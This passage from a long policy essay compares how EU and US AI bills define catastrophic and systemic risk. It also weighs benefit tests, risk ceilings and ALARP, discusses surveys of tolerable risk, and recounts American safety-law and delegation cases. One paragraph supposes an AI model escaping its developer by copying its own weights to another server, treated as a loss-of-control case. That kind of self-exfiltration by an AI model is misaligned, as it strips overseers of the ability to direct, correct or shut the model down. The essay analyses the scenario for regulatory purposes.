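The hypothetical cases considered under the American bills have different outcomes in Europe, assuming that each model is powerful enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules and that its maker has signed the Code.

The rules in both places cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The European Code's test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the damage they could do, so it would not matter whether the weapon could injure 60 people or 40. The Code also covers accidents.

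Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the European definition could cover the 60 suicides linked to a chatbot, because it does not require the harm to come from a single incident and the Code lists public mental health as an example. The company might still argue that the definition does not apply because less advanced chatbots do the same harm. Its duty to report is clearer, since a signatory that learns its model was involved in a death, even indirectly, must tell the AI Office within ten days. If the chatbot used manipulative techniques, Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation might also apply.

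European and American law differ most over the hiring model that rejected applicants because of their race, which the American definition does not cover. In Europe the company would have to consider discrimination when it looked for systemic risks, and report a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights within 15 days. The Act also classes hiring software as high-risk and will require its makers to check it for bias. The Code's drafters relied partly on these rules when they took discrimination off the compulsory list, but the requirements, which were due to start in August 2026, will not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants depend mainly on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

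European Union law is clearer than American law about a model that escapes its developer and harms nobody. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sets no minimum level of damage. If the model copied its own weights to another server, its developer would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while California would require a report only if somebody was hurt.

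Unlike the FRONTIER Act, European law does not exclude losses in share value, so the $5 billion market panic could count as a systemic risk. The Code lists economic security as an example, and a panic on that scale could well have a significant impact on the EU market. As with discrimination, though, the company would be the first to decide whether the risk was systemic.

All five cases therefore fall at least partly under European rules. But in the cases involving the suicides, the rejected applicants and the investors, the duty to assess the risk in advance depends heavily on a company's own analysis.

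### Who decides between the aims

When a law mentions innovation, health and fundamental rights in its first article, readers can see that it has more than one aim and that protecting people may mean giving something up. A mandate for "AI safety" alone would hide this trade-off, because officials could present almost any balance between the aims as a finding about what is safe.

The breadth also lets officials respond to new harms without waiting for legislators, whereas under the closed American lists they would have to wait. The Act's wording would probably allow the AI Office to decide, for example, that emotional dependence on chatbots threatens public health at scale.

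Outsiders would find it difficult to show that such a decision was wrong. Suppose a new model speeds up the search for medicines but is more biased against some dialects than its predecessor. The AI Office could cite fundamental rights to justify demanding changes that delayed the model by six months, or health and innovation to justify doing nothing. The Act requires a "high" level of protection for both health and rights, which doesn't help to choose between them.

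The European Union's decision to delay the high-risk rules is a real example of this kind of choice. In the preamble, legislators promise to ease the burden on companies "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and rights. Yet job applicants will wait sixteen more months for the new safeguards, because technical standards were late and legislators thought that starting on time would cost too much. The decision may have been sensible, and the elected politicians who made it published their reasons, but they did not acknowledge that anyone would be less well protected in the meantime.

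No legislature will vote on how the AI Office applies the definition of systemic risk. The office is part of the Commission, which Parliament can dismiss, so it is not an insulated agency of the kind Tucker had in mind. But the Commission also wants Europe's AI industry to succeed, which may affect which risks it pursues. The Code's chairs have asked the Commission to publish enforcement priorities that confine the duties to risks specific to the most advanced models. If it agreed, it could stop enforcing those duties for most risks of discrimination without any change to the Act.

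## How much risk is acceptable

A law can define a harm precisely and still leave open how much risk of it to allow. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the catastrophic risks that companies must deal with and also sets a standard for when a company has done enough about them. A company meets that standard when a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both.

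### The benefit test in the FRONTIER Act

Licensed independent verification organisations would apply this test to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting "one public standard" while leaving verifiers free to improve their methods. The clause, like the first article of the EU's AI Act, is explicit about its trade-off. It accepts some risk of mass death in return for benefits.

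Two honest verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because the bill does not specify whose benefits count or over what period. If a model earns its maker $20 billion by taking customers from rivals, the shareholders gain a great deal and the public may gain very little. A model may also earn most of its money within a couple of years, before a newer one replaces it, while a weapon designed with its help could remain dangerous for decades.

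The choice of what to compare a model with may matter even more. A new model might be worth $20 billion a year compared with having no such model at all, but only $2 billion compared with last year's version. A verifier could also compare it with the same model released three months later with better safeguards, in which case the benefit of releasing it now is three months' use. Estimates of risk also depend on the comparison, because a developer can argue that its model adds little danger if rival models already offer the same help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines for this added, or "marginal", risk.

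The bill also gives verifiers no way to compare financial damage with deaths. Its minimum thresholds for damage and casualties together imply a value of $20 million per casualty, but nothing in the bill requires anyone to use that figure.

The comparison also favours release. It counts all of a model's benefits, however small, but only catastrophic risks, so harms outside the definition, such as the 60 suicides linked to a chatbot, would not change the result. Once the benefits exceed the risk, the definition requires nothing further, even if a cheap safeguard would make the model much less dangerous.

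### Three ways to set a limit

Safety regulators have other ways to decide how much risk to allow. Suppose a model could cause one kind of disaster. Let *p* be the annual probability of that disaster, *N* the number of people it would kill, *v* the monetary value a regulator assigns to one death, and *B* the model's annual benefit.

- **Benefit test:** allow the model if *B* > *p* × *N* × *v*. The highest acceptable probability is therefore *B* ÷ (*N* × *v*).
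- **Ceiling:** allow the model only if *p* is no higher than a fixed limit, whatever the benefit.
- **Reasonable practicability:** require each further safeguard unless its cost is greater than *d* × *r* × *N* × *v*, where *r* is the amount by which the safeguard lowers the yearly probability and *d* is a number above one that favours safety.

British safety law relies heavily on the last of these, usually called "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) defines it as a duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefits gained. Because the benefit test applies to the model as a whole and ALARP applies to the next safeguard, a very profitable model could pass the benefit test and still fail ALARP if its maker had skipped an inexpensive precaution.

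The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, combines a ceiling with ALARP. It rules out risks above the ceiling except for exceptional reasons, and below the ceiling it expects companies to do whatever is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, gives these yearly figures:

| Risk | Yearly limit |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 is the most HSE would normally tolerate |
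| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 is the most HSE would normally tolerate |
| Death of either | 1 in 1 million or less is "broadly acceptable" |
| One accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site | More than 1 in 5,000 is intolerable |

The 50 deaths in the last row are almost the same as the casualty floor in the American bills. The bills' drafters did not explain their figure, but HSE explains that its criterion comes from studies of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers decided that the risk to people living nearby, after some improvements, was just tolerable. Elected politicians had therefore accepted a particular risk in a particular place before officials turned their decision into a general rule, an order that fits Tucker's view well.

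HSE treats these figures as guidelines. It warns that the limit for accidents killing 50 or more applies directly only to large industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a football crowd, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The limits on individual risk are also rarely decisive, since most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work.

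Public feeling sometimes overrides accident statistics in decisions about acceptable risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began to license adventure centres, although the past death rate was low and regulators normally reserved licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. People expected an especially high standard of care from organisations that look after children.

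HSE objects to each method used alone. It thinks a ceiling on risk can push regulators into planning for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories. The objection most relevant to the FRONTIER Act is that benefit tests "do not impose an upper bound on risk".

### One model under each test

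An example with invented figures shows how much these methods can differ. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and could help someone cause an epidemic that kills 10,000 people. A regulator that values each life at $13 million would count the epidemic as a $130 billion loss. The benefit test would allow the model as long as the yearly probability of the epidemic stayed below $20 billion ÷ $130 billion, or about 15%. HSE's ceiling of 1 in 5,000 is 0.02%, more than 700 times lower.

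| Possible deaths | Loss at $13 million per life | Highest yearly probability under the benefit test | Highest under the 1-in-5,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | $19.5 billion | 100% | 0.02% |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | About 15% | 0.02% |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | About 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 8 billion | $104 quadrillion | About 0.00002% | 0.02% |

The top row is the most disturbing. Under the benefit test, a company could release a model that was certain to kill 1,500 people a year, because the value assigned to their lives would be slightly less than the value of the model. Nothing in the clause rules out that result, though few members of Congress would defend it.

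The bottom row shows a weakness of a flat limit. HSE set its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, and a regulator who applied it to every larger disaster would treat 50 deaths and eight billion alike. Above about 7.7 million deaths, the benefit test is stricter than this limit. HSE refers to methods for adjusting the limit to other numbers of casualties. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 10,000 deaths would be one in a million a year.

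Small changes in the assumptions also greatly affect the limit set by the benefit test. Valuing each life at $20 million lowers the limit for 10,000 deaths from 15% to 10%. If the regulator instead counts only the $2 billion in benefits that the model adds over last year's version, the limit is about 1.5%.

ALARP leads to yet another result. Suppose the yearly probability of the epidemic is 1%, so the expected loss is $1.3 billion and the model passes the benefit test comfortably. ALARP would require a $300 million safeguard that halved the probability, because it would reduce the expected loss by $650 million. A second safeguard, costing $1 billion, would halve the probability again but save only $325 million. Its cost is about three times the saving, so a regulator who set *d* at five would require it and one who set *d* at two would not. Even with both safeguards, the remaining risk of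 0.25% would be far above HSE's ceiling.

There is still a case for the benefit test. Imagine a model that saves 5,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research but has a 0.03% yearly chance of causing the epidemic, which works out to an average of three deaths a year. Under a strict ceiling, the model would stay off the market and thousands would die of diseases it could have helped to cure. A supporter of the ceiling might reply that the company selling the model would usually estimate the lives saved, and that the people at risk from the epidemic never agreed to the exchange. That reply is strongest when the benefits are mostly commercial.

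All these methods have trouble with the risk of extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might justify their safety claims, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. No finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of an infinite loss, so the benefit test would then forbid any model to which someone could assign such a chance.

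A regulator could avoid this by giving extinction a finite price, but the result is hard to take seriously. Eight billion lives at $13 million each come to hundreds of times the world's yearly output. Economists often derive the value of a life from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves, but nobody has ever bought or sold the survival of humanity. The sum also leaves out future generations. Even a regulator who accepted this price would have to show that the yearly probability of extinction was below about one in five million, and nobody knows how to measure that probability.

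*Clear, Compelling Arguments* suggests ALARP because it lets a regulator ask whether a company could reasonably do more without the regulator first having to put a total value on humanity. This helps with cheap precautions. For expensive ones, the regulator still has to judge whether the cost is disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and if the loss is infinite, every precaution is justified, including not building the model. HSE thinks society refuses some hazards because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier might never have to decide whether such a risk is acceptable, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction might not count as "material".

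### How much evidence is enough

All these methods require an estimate of probability, which somebody has to accept or reject on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this step involves a value judgment, because how sure we should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad it would be to accept it wrongly. He wrote that we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

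Heather Douglas, who revived the idea in 2000, showed that these judgments also enter earlier in a scientist's work. In studies she discussed of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about whether some slides of liver tissue showed tumours. Scientists have to decide how to classify the doubtful slides before they can calculate any result. Counting them as tumours makes needless regulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger will be missed.

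People who test AI models face the same choice. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test in which evaluators send a model 520 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If the model would answer one in 100 such prompts harmfully, it has only about a 0.5% chance of giving 520 harmless answers, so a clean result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. By the paper's calculation, at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. But if the true rate is one in 1,000, the model has nearly a 60% chance of passing. At that rate, about ten of every 10,000 people who asked it for help with a weapon would get it.

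Evaluators can always send more prompts, so somebody must decide when to stop. An evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100 needs about 300 answers with no failures. One who wants to be 99.9% confident that it is below one in 1,000 needs about 6,900. The evaluator can calculate these numbers after choosing a failure rate and a level of confidence, but that choice depends on whether it would be worse to delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

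These calculations are also too optimistic, because they assume that the prompts are a random sample of what real attackers will try. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that confidence in such results depends on how representative the tests are, and that past results cannot guarantee future behaviour. It gives the example of a developer that judges a new model acceptable because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as ChatGPT and Gemini. This shows only that the model is about as safe as its competitors, which may not be safe enough.

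In some industries, published standards set how much evidence an engineer needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites car electronics and aircraft software, where the required rigour rises with the level of risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, before building or releasing a high-risk system, developers should have to show that its risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. When the evidence is inconclusive, this rule would keep the model off the market, whereas a rule that lets officials act only after they have found a danger would allow its sale. Legislators can therefore settle part of the problem of inductive risk by deciding who has to prove what, without specifying a probability.

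### Who sets the thresholds now

Companies mostly set their own limits on risk. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but does not set those thresholds. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must write criteria for accepting each systemic risk, justify them and include a safety margin. The AI Office can then question the criteria.

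Three leading developers differ in how they decide that a model has become dangerous at hacking, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without help. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking. The same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's, and outsiders often cannot check whether it has crossed either because the companies use private tests. Anterola and colleagues also fear that a company with weak thresholds will put pressure on stricter rivals to relax theirs.

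Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers mostly define these thresholds by what a model can do, rather than by the probability and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such descriptions can imply a tolerance for risk without stating it. For example, a company that adds safeguards only when a model can run an entire cyberattack accepts the danger from a model that can run most of one.

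*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 4% for how well it set a risk tolerance. The developer was evidently Google DeepMind, since the assessment quotes the same hacking threshold. In the framework, the company promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level but defined neither word. The assessment recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm.

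Anterola and colleagues propose a common method for estimating how much harm a model adds through hacking. They multiply the number of attempted attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage it does, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $5 million. The damage is $100 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The researchers then adjust this figure for how the company releases the model, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

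Good data for such a formula is scarce. One estimate of global cybercrime losses is about $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. They also deliberately avoid using the formula to decide whether a company may release a model. Even a perfect estimate of $125 million in extra harm would leave open whether that was too much.

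*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) focuses on this remaining decision. It argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose an acceptable failure rate, and that no major jurisdiction has yet chosen one for high-risk AI. It proposes a structured public debate, like the expert process behind aviation's one-in-a-billion standard. International standards bodies would then turn the agreed rates into technical rules. Aviation had accident records to work from, but the paper acknowledges that no such records exist for many of the emergencies in which people now use AI.

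Public debate would meet one of Tucker's conditions, but a risk limit agreed by experts would meet all of them only if legislators adopted it. If legislators adopt no limit, the question of how much risk is acceptable may go to judges, as it did in an American case about how much benzene workers could breathe.

### What risk people say they would accept

Surveys suggest the public would choose a much lower limit than a benefit test allows. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), by a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty per cent would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and most would support a delay of 50 years.

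The survey also found that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares this with forecasts of catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times too dangerous. That comparison is shakier than the answers about delay. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times the risk would mean about 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI, presumably an average over a small chance of an enormous disaster. People who said they wanted AI to be as safe as a plane may have meant only that it should rarely go wrong.

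Another Australian poll included a question close to the FRONTIER Act's. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% of Australians said AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits and 34% said the reverse, compared with 52% and 45% two years earlier. But respondents were judging AI as a whole and could count lost jobs and deepfakes among the risks, which a verifier applying the bill could not do.

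In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14% a year, seven times HSE's limit for a single chemical site. But the forecast covers every AI system in the world, so a regulator would have to divide the risk among thousands of systems before judging any one of them.

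*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing those of others. Its 272 participants thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. They thought five would still exceed 10% with practical precautions, including weapons and cyberattacks, but also unemployment and inequality. Neil Thompson, quoted by MIT Sloan, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable.

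The comparison with nuclear regulators' limits needs care, because those limits mainly concern deaths, while the study's examples of a catastrophe include both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion. An expert who expected AI to cause $100 billion in lost wages could therefore give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. The study's examples also imply a value of $100,000 per life, compared with $20 million in the American bills.

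Only one of these surveys asked the same people how much risk they expected and how much they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the government, between April and July 2026. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, so the sample may contain too many people who already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project.

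The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and asked how high a probability of one society should accept for the benefits of leading the world in AI. The largest group, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%. Another 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. Almost a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

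*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for its survey, reported that a majority of experts put the risk at or above their own limit. The majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. Nine of them gave an estimate and a limit in the same range, so their estimate might have been slightly below their limit. Only 25 people clearly thought the risk was higher than society should accept, and 22 clearly thought it was lower.

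## What older American safety laws and the courts did with the word "safe"

American legislators have put "safe" and similar words into many laws without specifying how much danger those words allow, and regulators have applied the laws to factories, reactors, food and chemicals. Anyone who thinks "AI safety" is too contested for a statute has to explain why it would work less well. If officials can protect workers under a mandate for "safe" employment, perhaps others can protect the public under a mandate for safe AI.

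The record supports this objection up to a point. Somebody eventually settled much of what the disputed words meant in each of the four laws below, but this took between ten and forty years, and legislators did it in only two cases.

| Law | Statutory words | Choice left open |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" | How much risk people living near a reactor should bear |
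| Food Additives Amendment, 1958 | Additives must be "safe", and none may "induce cancer in man or animal" | For carcinogens, none; for everything else, how sure of safety to be |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act, 1970 | "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" | How much employers must spend to prevent a few deaths |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" | Whether a chemical's usefulness can excuse the harm it does |

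### Benzene and the safe workplace

The workplace law is stricter about toxic substances. The secretary of labor must choose the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers "material impairment of health", even after a working lifetime of exposure.

Senators knew this wording was difficult. An earlier version would have protected workers from "any" impairment, and Senator Dominick asked what the secretary should do about mosquitoes in Florida. After talks with the bill's sponsors, Dominick proposed changing "any" to "material" and moving the reference to feasibility, and the Senate agreed. The new wording did not settle how much money an industry should have to spend to save a life. Senator Saxbe said somebody would have to identify what the terms meant, but Congress passed the law without doing so.

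The question became critical in a dispute over benzene, a liquid used in making motor fuels, solvents and detergents. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets these standards for the secretary, cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had strong evidence that benzene caused leukaemia at high concentrations, but very little evidence about concentrations below 10 parts per million. A study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when about 0.2 would have been normal, but the three had probably handled other carcinogens too. OSHA relied mainly on a general policy of assuming that any exposure to a carcinogen was dangerous unless someone proved otherwise, and then choosing the lowest limit the industry could bear.

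OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million, spend up to $205 million more in the first year, and pay about $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. On that estimate, the recurring costs alone would be about $100 million per death prevented. OSHA rejected the witness's estimate but offered none of its own, because it thought a precise estimate was impossible.

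The Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion of *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant risk" under the old limit. It did not need scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

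Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not "significant". But if regularly breathing petrol fumes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant.

The second risk, one in a thousand, is a million times the first, and the risk in the benzene dispute was close to the second. The witness's figure of two deaths in six years among about 30,000 workers is one in 90,000 a year, or roughly one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. Someone who thought one in a thousand was significant could hardly be sure that one in 2,000 was not. Stevens left OSHA to decide where significance began, so his test narrowed the value choice but did not remove it.

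Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote for a different reason. He argued that Congress had to choose between letting officials weigh lives against money and telling them to protect workers up to the point of wrecking an industry. In his view, Congress had avoided that choice by writing "feasible", which he called "a legislative mirage" because each member could see in it whatever he wanted. Wang similarly suggests that politicians value the term "AI safety" for its looseness.

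Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, thought Congress had made the choice in favour of workers and that his colleagues were replacing it with their own. He also warned that scientists often cannot measure a small risk well enough to prove it significant, so workers would bear the consequences of the uncertainty if officials had to wait for that proof.

Scalia, then a law professor, complained in *A Note on the Benzene Case* that a "three-one-one-four split" had given no conclusive answer to any general legal question. It had not decided, for instance, whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk. The following year, in a case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court took up that question and upheld a limit OSHA had set without such a comparison. OSHA adopted the 1 part per million limit for benzene again in 1987, this time with numerical estimates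 of the risk. The system worked in the end, but employers did not have to meet the lower limit for nine years after OSHA first adopted it.

### A number for reactors

The nuclear regulator chose its own number. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and in 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published numerical safety goals for reactors. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor may add an annual risk of at most one in 2 million. The commission set a matching goal of 0.1% for cancer deaths.

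Many people in the industry had wanted 1% instead. No engineer could have shown which figure was right, because the question was how much extra danger a community should accept in return for electricity. The commissioners chose a figure after public workshops and tried the goals out for two years before adopting them. Majone would probably approve of this procedure, but Tucker would want elected politicians to decide, as British ministers did when they accepted the risk at Canvey Island.

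The NRC's safety goals were a policy statement, not a regulation, though they influenced how the commission decided whether to require changes at existing plants. They also cover less than the phrase "adequate protection" suggests. The NRC acknowledges that they exclude the environment, worker safety, and activities away from reactors. They exclude safeguards too, which include protecting nuclear material from theft, so a reactor could meet the goals and still be easy to steal from.

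### Banning every carcinogen

Congress took the opposite approach to food additives that cause cancer, and tried to leave officials no judgment. The general rule for additives is flexible. Regulation's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads "safe" as requiring "reasonable certainty of no harm", which has never meant zero risk. The food-law scholar Merrill adds that officials may give no weight to an additive's economic benefits. But the Delaney Clause, named after the congressman who proposed it, bars officials from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose.

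By Tucker's standards this is an excellent objective. Elected politicians made the value choice themselves, and outsiders can check whether the regulator has obeyed. But it caused difficulty as scientists became much better at detecting carcinogens and at estimating how little harm some of them did. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes after estimating the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in 9 million for Red No. 19. The risk from the orange dye was far smaller than the one Stevens had called clearly insignificant, but in 1987 a federal appeals court reluctantly held that the matching clause for colourings contained no exception for trivial risks.

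The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if its benefits outweighed its risks. But if processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the Delaney Clause applied, so a farmer could lawfully sell grapes that it was illegal to turn into raisins. The EPA tried to exempt four pesticides whose risks it considered negligible, but according to LexPlug's summary of *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the court found that the clause permitted no such exemption.

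Congress had written one exception of its own, for drugs and feed given to farm animals. Farmers may use a carcinogen if tests find "no residue" of it in the meat. The rule therefore depends on the quality of the test, and a residue too small to detect in one decade may be measurable in the next, although the danger is the same. By 1995 government lawyers had concluded that the FDA could not treat a detected residue as "no residue" just because the cancer risk was insignificant.

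Cross recounts in *The Consequences of Consensus* that in August 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and gave them a new standard, based on a reasonable certainty that no harm will result. Congress had returned to a rule that required judgment, after nearly four decades with one that didn't. The clause still applies to other additives.

### Taking cost out of "unreasonable risk"

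The chemicals law of 1976 originally allowed the EPA to act against an "unreasonable risk". Officials had to weigh costs and other considerations against the danger before they could call a risk unreasonable, according to EDF (2015), an environmental group writing while Congress was debating reform of the law. The EPA might therefore allow a useful chemical but restrict a useless one that was equally toxic.

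In 2016 Congress kept the phrase "unreasonable risk" but changed how officials must apply it. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the EPA decides which existing chemicals may present such a risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The same rule applies to new chemicals, for which the EPA must also consider people who are especially exposed or susceptible. Once the EPA finds that an existing chemical presents an unreasonable risk, the Code requires the agency to restrict the chemical until it "no longer presents such risk". Officials can consider costs when choosing among restrictions that would achieve this.

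Legislators thus made clear that a chemical's usefulness does not make its risk any more reasonable. They left open another value question, which is the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable. If officials may not compare the danger with anything else, they have to find some limit in the danger itself.

Jacewicz (2020) argues that the two-step method also tempts agencies to "cheat" by letting costs influence the first step. An official who expects a ban to be ruinously expensive may report that a large risk is small instead of saying that the remedy costs too much. This misinforms the public about the danger and hides from voters that officials have put money first. Jacewicz proposes a preliminary stage at which agencies could openly decide which risks to assess first, to save resources without misstating a risk.

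### What the Constitution requires

Rehnquist's objection in the benzene case was constitutional. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may let officials work out the details of a law only if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used this test since 1928 and has found only two violations, both in 1935 and both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law. One provision let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum but gave no standard for when he should. The other let him approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any trade without defining the term.

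The Sixth Circuit's *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su* (2023), a federal appeals decision on the workplace safety law, lists some of the mandates that courts have upheld since. Congress has told officials to regulate radio in the "public interest", to set "just and equitable" prices for coal, and to control drugs when "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", and none of these phrases is clearer than "AI safety".

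In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect public health". It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary. That reading settles little, because someone still has to decide how much illness from dirty air is compatible with protecting public health. The Court also observed that Rehnquist would have accepted the toxic-substances provision in the workplace law if, like the clean air law, it had not allowed officials to consider costs. He wanted Congress to decide whether officials could consider costs, but he had not demanded that it set a numerical limit.

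Under *Whitman*, an agency cannot cure an invalid delegation by voluntarily adopting limits of its own. If Congress gave an AI office too little guidance, the office could not make the law valid by publishing a sensible list of catastrophic harms.

Allstates, an industrial contractor fined $10,000 over a catwalk injury, challenged OSHA's general power to issue safety standards, which isn't subject to the law's extra instructions for toxic substances. Two of the three judges upheld the law. They reasoned that OSHA may regulate only workplaces, must act when a hazard requires it, and may not act when the risk is too small. They relied partly on Stevens's requirement of a significant risk, which they thought followed from the statute's wording.

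Judge Nalbandian dissented. The law provides that the secretary "may" issue standards, and he took this to mean the secretary could also decline to issue them. He thought "appropriate" allowed almost anything, and that Congress must give more guidance when it hands over more power. Both sides cited the same 1969 dictionary. Nalbandian also pointed out that the government had argued in 1980 that the definition of a safety standard placed no real limit on OSHA, but now defended the law by relying on that definition as a limit.

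The Supreme Court declined to hear *Allstates Refractory Contractors, LLC v. Su*. Justice Thomas (2024) dissented from that decision, writing that the workplace law might be the broadest delegation in the federal code. OSHA had used it to regulate things as different as lawnmower design and contact between trainers and whales at SeaWorld. He suggested that nobody would let Congress authorise the tax service to impose any tax it considered "appropriate". Justice Gorsuch also wanted to hear the case, and Thomas counted at least five justices who had shown interest in reconsidering the Court's approach to delegation.

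In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court kept the intelligible-principle test by six votes to three. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for it, and Congress told the commission to collect a "sufficient" amount. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the challengers had asked the Court to abandon the test. They argued in particular that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the charge.

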